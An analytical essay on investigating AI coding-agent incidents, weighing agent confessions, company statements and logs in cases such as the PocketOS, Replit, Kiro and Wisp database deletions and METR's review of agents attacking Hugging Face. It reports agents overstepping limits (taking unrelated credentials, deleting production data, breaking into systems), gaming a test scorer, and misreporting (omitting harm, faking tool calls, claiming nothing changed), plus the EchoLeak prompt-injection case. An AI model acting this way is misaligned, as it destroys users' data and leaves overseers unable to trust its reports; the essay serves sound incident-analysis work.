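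The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, for ABC News, Leib (2026) quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, but Techzine reports that some recent data could not be fully recovered, which was Crane's position before Railway stepped in.

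The missing safeguards are easy to establish without asking the agent. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the older route that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. A reply to sungkhum in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* gives the same explanation. Railway has since added the delay to the older route. A token with narrower permissions would have blocked the request. Crane complains that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens restricted to one project or one environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

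Reports differ on the date and the credential. Leib calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, gives 24 April, as does Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, which fits Crane's remark that 23 April was the day before. The error about the date is harmless, but the descriptions of the credential affect the diagnosis. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* calls it a root API token, Cooper spoke of an agent "granted" a token with full permissions, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes PocketOS as using the agent on live infrastructure. In Crane's version, nobody gave the agent a token and it went looking for one. An agent has some reason to think its user approves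 of what a token allows if it was given the token for its work, but much less if it took the token from an unrelated file, so its decision looks more like a misjudgement of what Crane had authorised.

### What the confession contains

Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without verifying this or checking whether staging and production shared the volume. It also said that it had not read Railway's documentation, that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Other records could confirm only some of these statements.

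| What the agent wrote | What could check it |
|---|---|
| It ran a destructive action | The published command, which Railway confirms carrying out |
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | Crane's prompts to the agent |
| It did not check the volume ID or read the documentation | The tool calls before the deletion |
| Its rules forbade the action | The text of the rules |
| It guessed that only staging would be affected | No record of its actions, though a message written before the command could support it |
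| It did not understand what it was doing | No record of its actions |

Crane's post reproduces the command but not the prompts, the earlier tool calls or anything the agent wrote before it acted. Even a full log would leave some doubt about the third row, because the model may have been trained on Railway's documentation even if the agent didn't open it during the session.

The rules are the easiest part to check, and the confession is wrong about at least one of them. The agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them, with forced pushes and hard resets as examples. A request to delete a Railway volume is not a Git command. The agent argued that the rule still applied because deleting a volume is far worse than a forced push, which is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose. But if the rule applies only by analogy, the agent had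 to infer the user's objection, so breaking the rule isn't clearly instruction disregard.

Some reports removed this difficulty by altering the quotation. Notebookcheck's *AI coding agent rips through startup's entire production database in 9 seconds* prints the rule without the word "git", as a ban on all destructive or irreversible commands. A report republished by the AI Incident Database paraphrases it the same way. Anyone classifying the incident from either text would reasonably conclude that the agent broke an explicit order. PocketOS also had project rules, which Crane mentions but doesn't quote, and one of them may have covered the deletion.

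The claim about guessing describes a prediction error. The agent could have mistaken the production volume for a staging volume, or it could have known that the two environments shared a volume and expected the command to affect only staging's part of it. In either case, it would probably have stopped if someone had told it that the command would delete the live database. But even if the guess had been right, the agent would have deleted a staging volume that nobody had asked it to delete. Crane might have objected to that too, although he would have lost only test data. The confession may therefore also describe a misread objection, but the prediction error accounts for the loss of the production database.

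Readers have drawn different diagnoses from the agent's statement. Crane emphasised the broken rules and presented the text as "the agent on the record, in writing". HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* took the same view. Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had decided deletion was a reasonable step, and that agents often have a wrong picture of the difference between staging and production. His explanation is plausible, but he cites no record of what this agent had written or considered. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, has a summary that blames the agent for "misinterpreting a routine task". The page labels the summary as AI-generated, and nothing in Crane's account supports that claim of misinterpretation. Crane describes an agent that understood the task, met an obstacle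 and chose a drastic way round it.

Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, cautioned that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis and so isn't wholly reliable. It can be hard to tell where Crane is drawing on that self-diagnosis. He writes in his narrative that the agent decided to "fix" the mismatch by deleting a volume, and the word "fix" also appears in quotation marks in the agent's confession. If Crane took the agent's purpose from the confession, the two passages are one piece of evidence.

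### How a model comes to write an apology

When a user asks an agent why it did something, the agent's program sends the language model the transcript with the question added at the end, and the model writes a reply that fits that text. The program keeps no separate record of motives for the model to consult. The text the model wrote while deciding may still be in the transcript, but some programs remove it, and compaction may have replaced it with a summary.

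Suppose the developer in the invented shop switches to another company's model after the pictures disappear and asks, "Why did you delete them?" The new model receives a transcript in which the assistant emptied the folder, and it will probably apologise in the first person for a decision that a different model made. Its explanation may be correct, because it can read the listing and see that nobody commented on the arrow on line 31. But it is inferring the reason from the transcript, as an investigator would.

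One advantage of the original model over a replacement is that it still has whatever tendencies led it to issue the command. It also shares a handicap with Fischhoff's subjects, because its input includes the outcome. By the time it explains itself, the transcript shows that the pictures are gone and the developer is angry. Live Science also notes that earlier studies found AI agents acting sycophantically toward users. An agent that does this will accept the blame even if the user has identified the wrong fault.

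The diagnosis can therefore come from the wording of the question. A model asked "Why didn't you check where the link led?" may answer that it failed to check, which sounds like a prediction error. If it is asked "Why did you ignore what I wanted?" after the same transcript, it may answer that it put its own idea of tidiness first, which sounds like a misread objection.

The PocketOS confession may be an example. It opens by quoting an order never to guess, written in capitals with an expletive, and the agent then says that guessing is exactly what it did. It goes on to cite the rule about Git as a further point, which it attributes to its "system rules". Crane doesn't reproduce the wording of his question, so the order never to guess could have come from PocketOS's project rules or from an angry message he sent. Either way, the idea of guessing was probably already in the model's input when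 it explained that it had guessed.

How much an agent's claim to have guessed tells an investigator can depend on the wording of the question. Suppose, using invented figures, that after a neutral question the probability that an agent says it guessed is 0.6 if it made a prediction error and 0.15 if it misread the user's objection. The claim is then four times as likely under prediction error, so an investigator who began with even odds between the two would now put prediction error at 80%. If the question is an accusation of guessing, the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.6, and the same claim would raise prediction error only to 57%.

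A user can check for this effect by making several copies of the session as it stood before the question and asking each copy a differently slanted question. If the agent blames carelessness in one copy and disobedience in another, neither answer is strong evidence of the cause. An answer that stays the same across the copies is better evidence, although the model could still be repeating the same plausible mistake.

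Agents also explain their actions in terms taken from human stories. After Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's database, Fortune (2025) reported that the agent admitted to panicking in response to empty queries. A log could show whether the queries came back empty, but it could not confirm the panic. A reader who accepts the word "panic" may picture an agent that knew it was doing something dangerous and lost control, but an agent that misunderstood an empty result could have issued the same commands.

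### Tests of the accounts

Agents often underreport harm they caused when nobody has accused them of it, though they may admit too much once accused. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents, ran current models on them, and used code to check the files, databases and sent mail for harm afterwards. They then compared the results with the final message in which the agent reports on its finished task. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%), and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49 (37%).

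These counts combine omissions with denials, so they don't show how often an agent hid something it had recognised. An agent that has mistaken a production database for a test copy will finish by reporting that the tests pass, because nothing in its session shows that anything went wrong. A user therefore has reason to check the data even when the final message reports success. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how accurate agents are when a user confronts them, and they exclude the agents' own accounts from their evidence about causes.

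For simpler tasks, researchers can compare a model's explanation with what happened inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the one, instead of the method it had used.

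*Self-Interpretability* (2025), by Plunkett and colleagues, weakens the claim that a model's self-description is always invention. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices, such as between flats or holidays, that followed randomly generated preferences. The models could then report with some accuracy how much weight they gave to each feature, and further training improved their reports. However, the study tested lasting preferences, not what an agent expected a single command to do. The researchers could also check the reports because they had set the preferences themselves, while Crane had nothing comparable to check the confession against.

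A reasoning trace avoids the worst problems of a confession because the model writes it before the outcome and before any accusation, but it can still leave out what drove the choice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it and should have appeared in a complete trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a detailed trace isn't necessarily a complete one. Both models are now old, and they were answering exam questions rather than running commands.

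A single trace that doesn't mention a hazard is therefore weak evidence that the agent missed it. Suppose an agent that recognised a hazard would mention it 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, and an agent that missed it would never mention it. An investigator who starts at even odds and finds no mention should lower the probability that the agent recognised the hazard from 50% to about 43%.

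Silence across many traces is more informative. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol read 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had already received a tool output that showed the hazard. In 15 sessions, the agent quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk. The agent did not name the hazard in its own text before the harmful step in any of the 164 sessions. If agents had recognised the hazard in just 20 of these sessions and mentioned it 25% of the time, the chance of finding no mention would be about 0.3%. The 25% rate comes from a different kind of task, and the calculation treats the sessions as independent, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, the result fits prediction error much better than it fits agents that routinely saw the danger and went ahead.

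### Using an agent's account

An agent's account of its own action can be unreliable and still lead an investigator to good evidence. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not checked whether the volume ID was shared across environments, and Railway's records could show whether it was. The transcript could show where the agent got the ID and whether a label beside it read "production". If one did, the agent already had the information it said it hadn't checked, and the fault would lie in how it used that information. If the agent saw only the ID without a label, a clearer listing might have prevented the loss.

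An agent's account can also be useful because it is prompt. The warning from the agent that deleted 48,218 files was useful whether or not it explained the junctions correctly, because a user who learns of a deletion quickly can stop further work before it overwrites what remains.

What an agent wrote before acting deserves more weight than what it wrote afterwards, particularly when the action matches it, as with the notes in Summer Yue's screenshot. If the PocketOS agent had written "removing the broken staging volume" just before its request, that line would be much stronger evidence for the claim about guessing than the confession is, because the lost database and Crane's anger could not have influenced it.

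Words that form part of the action are even better evidence, such as the guard that the script in the junctions case reportedly contained. A command that names a staging environment is better evidence of what the agent intended than a later statement that it had meant staging. The request that Crane published includes an ID but doesn't name an environment.

Anyone who wants to question an agent should save the session first. Each question and answer lengthens the conversation, and if that triggers a compaction, the model will explain the deletion from a summary of it.

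## What companies say about the cause

The companies that make agents, and the companies whose systems the agents work on, usually hold records that users never see, so their statements could settle questions that a user's post or an agent's apology leaves unanswered. But they also have products to sell, and they choose which records to release. In three cases, readers can compare a company's account with a conflicting one.

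### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was trying out Replit's agent and posting about it as he went. According to Fortune, the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that a "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable.

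Masad's confirmation is more credible because Replit made both the agent and the platform it worked on, so he had no other supplier to blame. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, because the agent was wrong. Taken literally, this means the deletion never happened, which contradicts Masad's confirmation. Lemkin probably meant that the loss wasn't permanent. The agent had told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work, and he then recovered the data himself.

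Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer about the rollback or lacked information about what the platform could restore. If it lacked that information, it could also have been wrong about which database its commands would reach. This possibility is weak evidence for a prediction error, since a model can have correct information about one part of a platform but not another.

The case counts as instruction disregard because the agent broke a freeze, and Lemkin had repeated the rule so often that compaction is less likely to have removed every trace of it. But the rule covered changes of any kind, so breaking it doesn't show that the agent expected to lose data. The agent may have run something it took to be harmless, such as a test, and broken the freeze without knowing it. Or it may have knowingly made a change because the task seemed to need one, without expecting to erase records.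 In either case it also made a prediction error, unlike an agent that expected to lose the records and went ahead.

Masad's wording gives some support to prediction error. An agent working "in development" would normally expect its commands to reach a development database, and one of the fixes Masad announced was to separate the development and production databases automatically. If they were not separate at the time, the agent could easily have been wrong about which database its commands would reach. But it may have known they were not separate, for instance from a settings file. Masad's post includes neither the command that did the damage nor anything the agent wrote beforehand. When Wang and colleagues recreated the incident, they had the agent reach the live records through a test suite, but that step is their reconstruction.

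A missing safeguard is easier to infer. Masad wrote that Replit had heard "the 'code freeze' pain" and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. Replit would have little reason to build this mode if users already had one, so the freeze was probably an instruction in the conversation that the software did not enforce.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

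In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending. The public learned of it in February 2026 from the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which cited four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

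Amazon replied the next day in a blog post, which GeekWire identifies as *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. Amazon attributed the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said someone had misconfigured a role, which is a set of permissions.

Both accounts can be true. The newspaper's sources describe the agent's decision, and Amazon describes the missing limit that let it take effect. Amazon does not deny in its post that Kiro deleted the environment. The two sides also largely agree about the missing limit. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's AI tools were given the same permissions as the engineers operating them, and that the engineers involved had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had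 "broader permissions than expected".

Amazon and Gizmodo disagree about whether the agent's decision was a cause. Amazon argues that the same issue could have occurred with any developer tool or with a manual action. This is true of the permissions, since any person or program with the same role could have deleted the environment, but another person or program might not have chosen to. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but that in this case an agent did. Either a narrower role or a different choice by the agent would have prevented the interruption, so the broad role and the agent's choice were both causes.

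The reported phrase is only a hint of what the agent misjudged. An agent that plans to delete and recreate an environment foresees the deletion, but it also expects to end with a working one. If it did not foresee that customers would lose the service for hours, it made a prediction error. If it foresaw the interruption but assumed the engineers would accept it for the sake of a clean repair, it misread their objection. It is also unclear whether the quoted words came from Kiro, Amazon's internal postmortem or the people who spoke to the newspaper.

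Amazon doesn't say how long the "brief" interruption lasted or what the engineer had asked Kiro to do, which are the facts that would help most. It gives more detail about the impact, saying that the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. The Decoder places the outage in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. The small impact may be a good reason not to worry about the outage, but it doesn't help explain why the agent chose to delete something.

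Amazon employees told the Financial Times about a second, earlier disruption, which three of them linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon answered that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". A day later, it called the claim that a second event "impacted AWS" entirely false. The two replies are compatible if something went wrong but did not affect AWS. Someone who read only the later reply could easily conclude that there had been no second incident.

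### The Swedish television edit

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition due to start on 22 November. Örn (2026) summarised the claim in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* for the news service Omni. According to unnamed sources, the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to the server that held the edited episodes, and the agent had permanently deleted the whole project. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about an AI agent.

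TV4 then became more definite. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that this was not a case of an AI agent acting on its own. She added that most production companies now use AI, and that the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had failed. At about three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had traced the loss to "the human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI". Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment and referred questions to TV4. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* adds that TV4's newsroom had repeated the claim about the agent before publishing Lindqvist's denial.

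Outsiders can't check the finding, because TV4 has kept the details private. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that Lindqvist ruled out an independent agent before the investigation, though she also said it wasn't clear what had happened. In Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, she doesn't entirely rule out AI involvement.

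The denials also differ in scope. A statement that no agent acted on its own would still be true if an employee had told an agent to clear a folder and named the wrong one. "Not AI" sounds broader, yet Amazon used the same words about an incident in which it acknowledged that an AI tool had played a part. The plainest reading of TV4's finding is that a person deleted the files, which would leave no agent's decision to diagnose. But "the human factor" could also describe an employee who gave an agent a mistaken order or too much access. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* had asked what the AI, if there was one, was told to do, and TV4 has not answered.

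Aftonbladet's sources may have been partly right. If Mastiff did connect an agent to its server shortly before the files vanished, staff would naturally have suspected the agent, whether or not it had touched the edit.

Wang and colleagues treat the story that an agent caused the Swedish deletion as false. They checked 253 reported incidents against the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's postmortem or the victim's own account. They confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two, including the Swedish deletion, conflicted with their sources. Leaving the deletion out of a catalogue of agent incidents is sensible, because the only evidence that an agent was involved comes from unnamed people. Still, TV4 has published its finding without the evidence behind it.

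News outlets gave the finding different prominence. C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* led with it, as did Priestley's (2026) *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, published five days after the first reports. Tom's Hardware put the agent in its headline and opening sentence and reported the finding further down. Anyone compiling incidents from headlines would record a different cause depending on the outlet.

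### Who gains from which diagnosis

The agent's maker, the infrastructure provider and the customer each have reason to prefer some diagnoses to others.

| Party | Diagnosis that suits it | Diagnosis that hurts it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's maker | The customer or the provider left out a permission limit | The agent ignored a clear instruction |
| Infrastructure provider | The agent made a reckless decision | The provider's system carried out a destructive request without a check |
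| Customer | The agent broke a stated rule, or the provider had no check | The customer granted too much access or approved the command |

A prediction error damages the maker less than disregard does, because the maker can point to something unusual in the customer's setup. In the PocketOS case, the customer and the provider each wrote mostly about the faults of others.

Amazon filled all three roles in the Kiro case, so it could only choose which part of the company to blame. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon sells Kiro by subscription and had set a goal for 80 percent of its staff to use it weekly. A flaw in the agent's judgement would threaten both the sales and that goal, but one engineer's misconfigured access role would not.

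The Financial Times's sources had interests too. Some Amazon employees told the newspaper they doubted that AI tools were useful, and Amazon was tracking how much employees used them. Gizmodo reports that engineers wanted tools such as Claude instead of Kiro. An employee with that grievance might be quick to blame Kiro for an outage.

TV4 had less to gain than Amazon from its choice of diagnosis. Mastiff would look careless whether an employee had deleted the edit or had let an agent delete it, so TV4 could blame its supplier either way. That makes the finding somewhat more credible. But TV4's first account of the loss came from the production, and both companies may have been glad to end a story about AI.

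A company's stake in the explanation affects how much weight its statement deserves, though it doesn't make the statement false. Suppose, with invented figures, that Lemkin's posts alone made the deletion 80% likely, and that Masad would be 50% likely to confirm the deletion if it had happened and 1% likely if it hadn't. His confirmation would raise the probability of the deletion to 99.5%. Suppose also that Amazon would be 90% likely to write "not AI" if Kiro had made a reasonable choice and 75% likely if it had made a poor one. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely should then put the probability of a reasonable choice at only about 55%.

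It therefore helps to judge each claim in a statement separately. Readers can largely accept Amazon's admission that it had misconfigured access to its own production systems, because this is embarrassing for a cloud company. The claim "not AI" in the same sentence protects a product, and the admission doesn't confirm it. The same applies to customers' admissions, such as Alexey Grigorev's remark, which Nolan quotes, that he had "over-relied on the AI agent".

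### What a repair reveals

Masad announced separate databases and better rollback, along with the planning mode. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access and trained its staff. Such repairs are little help in identifying the cause. A company is about equally likely to add a review step whether the agent mistook the environment, misread the engineer's wishes or ignored an order, because a competent reviewer will reject a harmful deletion in each case.

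Experiments by Wang and colleagues illustrate that a confirmation step can prevent harm without revealing the reason for an agent's decision. In some of their rebuilt incidents, a simulated user had to confirm the agent's actions, and five models caused no harm in 135 sessions. The simulated user approved only what the task had asked for, so it would have rejected a deletion outside the task regardless of the agent's reason for proposing it. Real users are less strict. Confirmation also lowered GPT-5.6-luna's task completion rate, from 94 of 234 sessions without a defence to 7 of 27 with confirmation.

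Better rollback doesn't explain the agent's decision either, because it helps only after the loss. Readers could learn a little more from the separation of databases. If an agent could still obtain the production credentials, separation would mainly protect against an agent that was wrong about where it was working. If Replit also put those credentials out of the agent's reach, the change would stop a deliberate deletion too. It isn't clear from Masad's short description which of these Replit did.

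The changes a company makes after an incident are better evidence about the missing safeguard. Amazon's decision to make peer review mandatory fits the employees' claim that the engineers had worked without a second approval. But companies under public pressure may add checks that would not have caught the original command. Amazon and Replit also each announced several changes at once, so if no similar incident follows, outsiders can't tell which change worked.

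Readers could learn more about a company's diagnosis from a narrower repair. If a company changed only the label its tools display beside a production database, it presumably believed that the agent had misidentified the database. Readers would still have to ask what that belief was based on.

### Records that only the company has

The best reason to take a company's diagnosis seriously is that it may be based on logs. Amazon can look up the permissions that the engineer's role had in December, and Replit is likely to have the commands that its agent ran. Dismissing their statements as public relations may overlook the best-informed source. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even a careful replication does not give them access to the company's logs. A company can have good reasons to withhold its logs, since they may expose customers' data or weaknesses in its systems.

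Amazon has a procedure for learning from mistakes, called Correction of Error, which it says it applies to incidents whether or not customers noticed them. Its staff wrote a postmortem of the December interruption, but TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the company never published it. The public therefore has to take Amazon's word on whether the agent's decision was reasonable, and Amazon has most reason to be defensive about that point.

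Some companies disclose much more. In July 2026, agents in a security evaluation run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Wang and colleagues, the companies involved published reports, and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, read the agents' messages and transcripts. METR could tell that when the trouble began, the agents had been trying to find a way to cheat on a task they could not complete.

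Anthropic published a report in October 2026 on unintended actions by its own models. Observator News describes one case from it, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent invented information about an unsolved murder to an American police website during a test. The Insider mentions another, in which the company's agents filed 20 false and incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. A company is unlikely to invent such stories about its own product, so readers can accept that the events happened. But transcripts are needed to support Anthropic's explanation that models given impossible tasks may adopt unintended strategies.

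Internal documents can change as well. In March 2026 Amazon held a meeting about a series of outages on its shopping website and app. Nolan reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that, according to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents had involved AI and that the cause was "unrelated to AI". The deletion may have corrected an error, since a single incident is not a trend, or it may have spared the company embarrassment. An investigator would need records of the changes written before the outages to tell which explanation is right.

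## What complete logs and transcripts can settle

A company, or a user whose program saves its sessions, can read what the agent received, wrote and did, in order. To work out which of these records an investigator needs, Ezell and colleagues first sorted the causes of incidents into three groups. *System factors* stay the same from one use to the next: the training data and feedback, the training methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model and its tools. *Contextual factors*, such as a vague task, a tool with too much access or a web page with false information, are specific to one use. *Cognitive errors* are flaws in the agent's own observation, understanding, decision-making or execution.

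Any of the four kinds of error could have emptied the folder of pictures in the invented shop. If the model overlooked the arrow on line 31, it made an error of observation. If it detected the arrow but didn't recognize that it marked a link, it made an error of understanding. If it identified what the pictures were for and inferred that the developer would be glad to lose them, it made an error of decision-making, the category in which Ezell and colleagues include misinterpreting a user's intentions. If it put a stray space in the command, it made an error of execution.

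Prediction error therefore falls mostly under observation and understanding, and misread objection under decision-making. One exception is an agent that empties folders out of habit, without forming any expectation. It has made a prediction error, but Ezell and colleagues count relying on such a habit as poor decision-making. A missing safeguard, which isn't a cognitive error, is a contextual factor if the agent had more access than it needed and a system factor if the scaffolding lacked a check.

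### Which record tests which explanation

Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools, and match each to their three groups of factors. Investigators can also match these records to the competing explanations of a mishap.

| Record | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
| System prompt and the user's messages | Whether the agent broke a stated rule or had to infer an objection |
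| Tool outputs and other text the model received | Whether the hazard was visible before the act |
| Reasoning traces and messages from before the act | What the agent expected, and what it thought the user wanted |
| Commands and their results | What the agent did, and whether it made a slip |
| Logs of the scaffolding | Whether a summary dropped a rule, and whether a check ran |
| Permissions, and how the agent got access | Which safeguard was missing |
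| State of the tool before and after | Whether the agent's expectation was correct |
| Model version, settings and access to the system | Nothing directly, but they make a rerun possible |

Ezell and colleagues mark the user's prompts in their table as evidence about context only. That seems too narrow for agent mishaps, because without the prompts nobody can tell whether the agent misread an objection or disobeyed an order.

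AI companies may delete these records or never store them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. Other facts, such as which accounts the agent could use, may be known only to the user.

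Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, to show what is lost without logs. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and the public advisories describe what happened, but they don't establish why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have mistaken them for its user's request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Teaching the model to tell a user's words from an email's would address only the first fault. To choose between the two explanations, Ezell and colleagues would want the logs of what the model read and wrote, its reasoning traces, and a record of how Microsoft changed its defences.

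### Reading back from the command

An investigator with a full log can start at the harmful command and work backwards. The last tool output before the command shows what information the agent had just received. If that output revealed the hazard, the agent failed to use it. If it didn't, a better tool might have prevented the harm. The investigator then reads anything the agent wrote about what the command would do, and searches the whole session, including the system prompt and any compaction summary, for a rule that covered the act. Finally, the investigator establishes which permissions were in force, which may be recorded in account settings rather than in the log.

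Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published in July 2026, describes how the company, which sells software for publishing blogs, found that Claude Code had wiped its production database. The team first checked the database's internal records, which showed that something had removed whole tables and created new ones, rather than deleting rows. Only the tables managed by Prisma, a tool for changing a database's structure, were affected. So the team searched nearly 2,000 saved Claude Code sessions for Prisma commands and found one from the time of the wipe.

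The agent had asked Prisma to compare the database's planned structure with its real one. Prisma does this with a disposable second database, which it wipes and rebuilds. The agent gave the production database's address for both the real database and the disposable one. Seconds earlier it had written "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes", and immediately afterwards it reported that production was healthy and that it had changed nothing.

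This is strong evidence for a prediction error, because the agent stated a false expectation before anyone knew the outcome. The agent was wrong about what the command does, but it does not seem to have mistaken production for a test copy. Its command refers to the address by the name PROD, and its report calls the database "Prod", so a clearer label on the database would probably not have helped. Wisp emphasises that a leftover settings file had put production credentials within the agent's reach. That explains how the agent could do the damage, and read-only credentials would have helped.

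Two steps of the diagnosis remain open because Wisp published neither the user's request nor the last tool output before the command. "Read-only checks only" may have been the agent's own plan or an instruction from the user that it was repeating. If the user gave that instruction, the agent also unknowingly violated it.

Wisp's account seems to have no independent confirmation. It appears on a company blog that advertises the company's product and recommends a commercial logging service. Its details are consistent. The log records the command at 14:32:39, and the first new user account in the empty database was created at 14:33:51, which is 72 seconds later, as Wisp says. The two times come from separate systems, but Wisp held both records and released only excerpts. It calls the transcript "immutable", although it was an ordinary, editable file on a developer's computer. There is no sign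 that anyone edited it, and a company gains little by inventing a story about its own stray credentials. The account is probably accurate, but the diagnosis depends on one quoted line, and outsiders can't read the transcript around it.

### What METR could conclude about motive

METR had far better access when it investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

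METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks that many had found impossible. From the outside, they might have seemed to be stealing the answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat and because they were inclined to help other agents.

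These findings are strong evidence against a misread objection. The instructions specified which method the agents should use, and an agent that writes that an action is out of scope and then takes it has recognised the objection. Hugging Face's own records could have shown what the agents did to its systems, but not that they recognised the objection. However, agents also received requests from other agents and may have treated them as instructions.

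The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached an answer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up such a check. The transcripts alone could establish what the agents expected, but METR could tell that the expectation was wrong only by knowing how OpenAI had configured the test.

Some of the uncertainty came from the records. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. About 7% contained tool calls the agents had faked, so the transcript showed one command while another ran. All the fakes METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR also had no access to the main model involved, so it couldn't rerun that model on the same decisions.

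There was also so much text that METR had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. These readers made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so METR warns that its picture of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable. The investigators also lacked context. They thought one recurring term referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

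OpenAI set the period that METR could examine, agreed with METR on seven questions to answer, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The excluded questions included how training had produced the behaviour, so the transcripts gave good evidence of what the agents were trying to do, but not of why OpenAI's models were disposed to do it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to study the role of training too, and that a full investigation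 could take weeks or months.

### Having a model read the log

Few mishaps will receive that much attention, so researchers have tried to automate reading the logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

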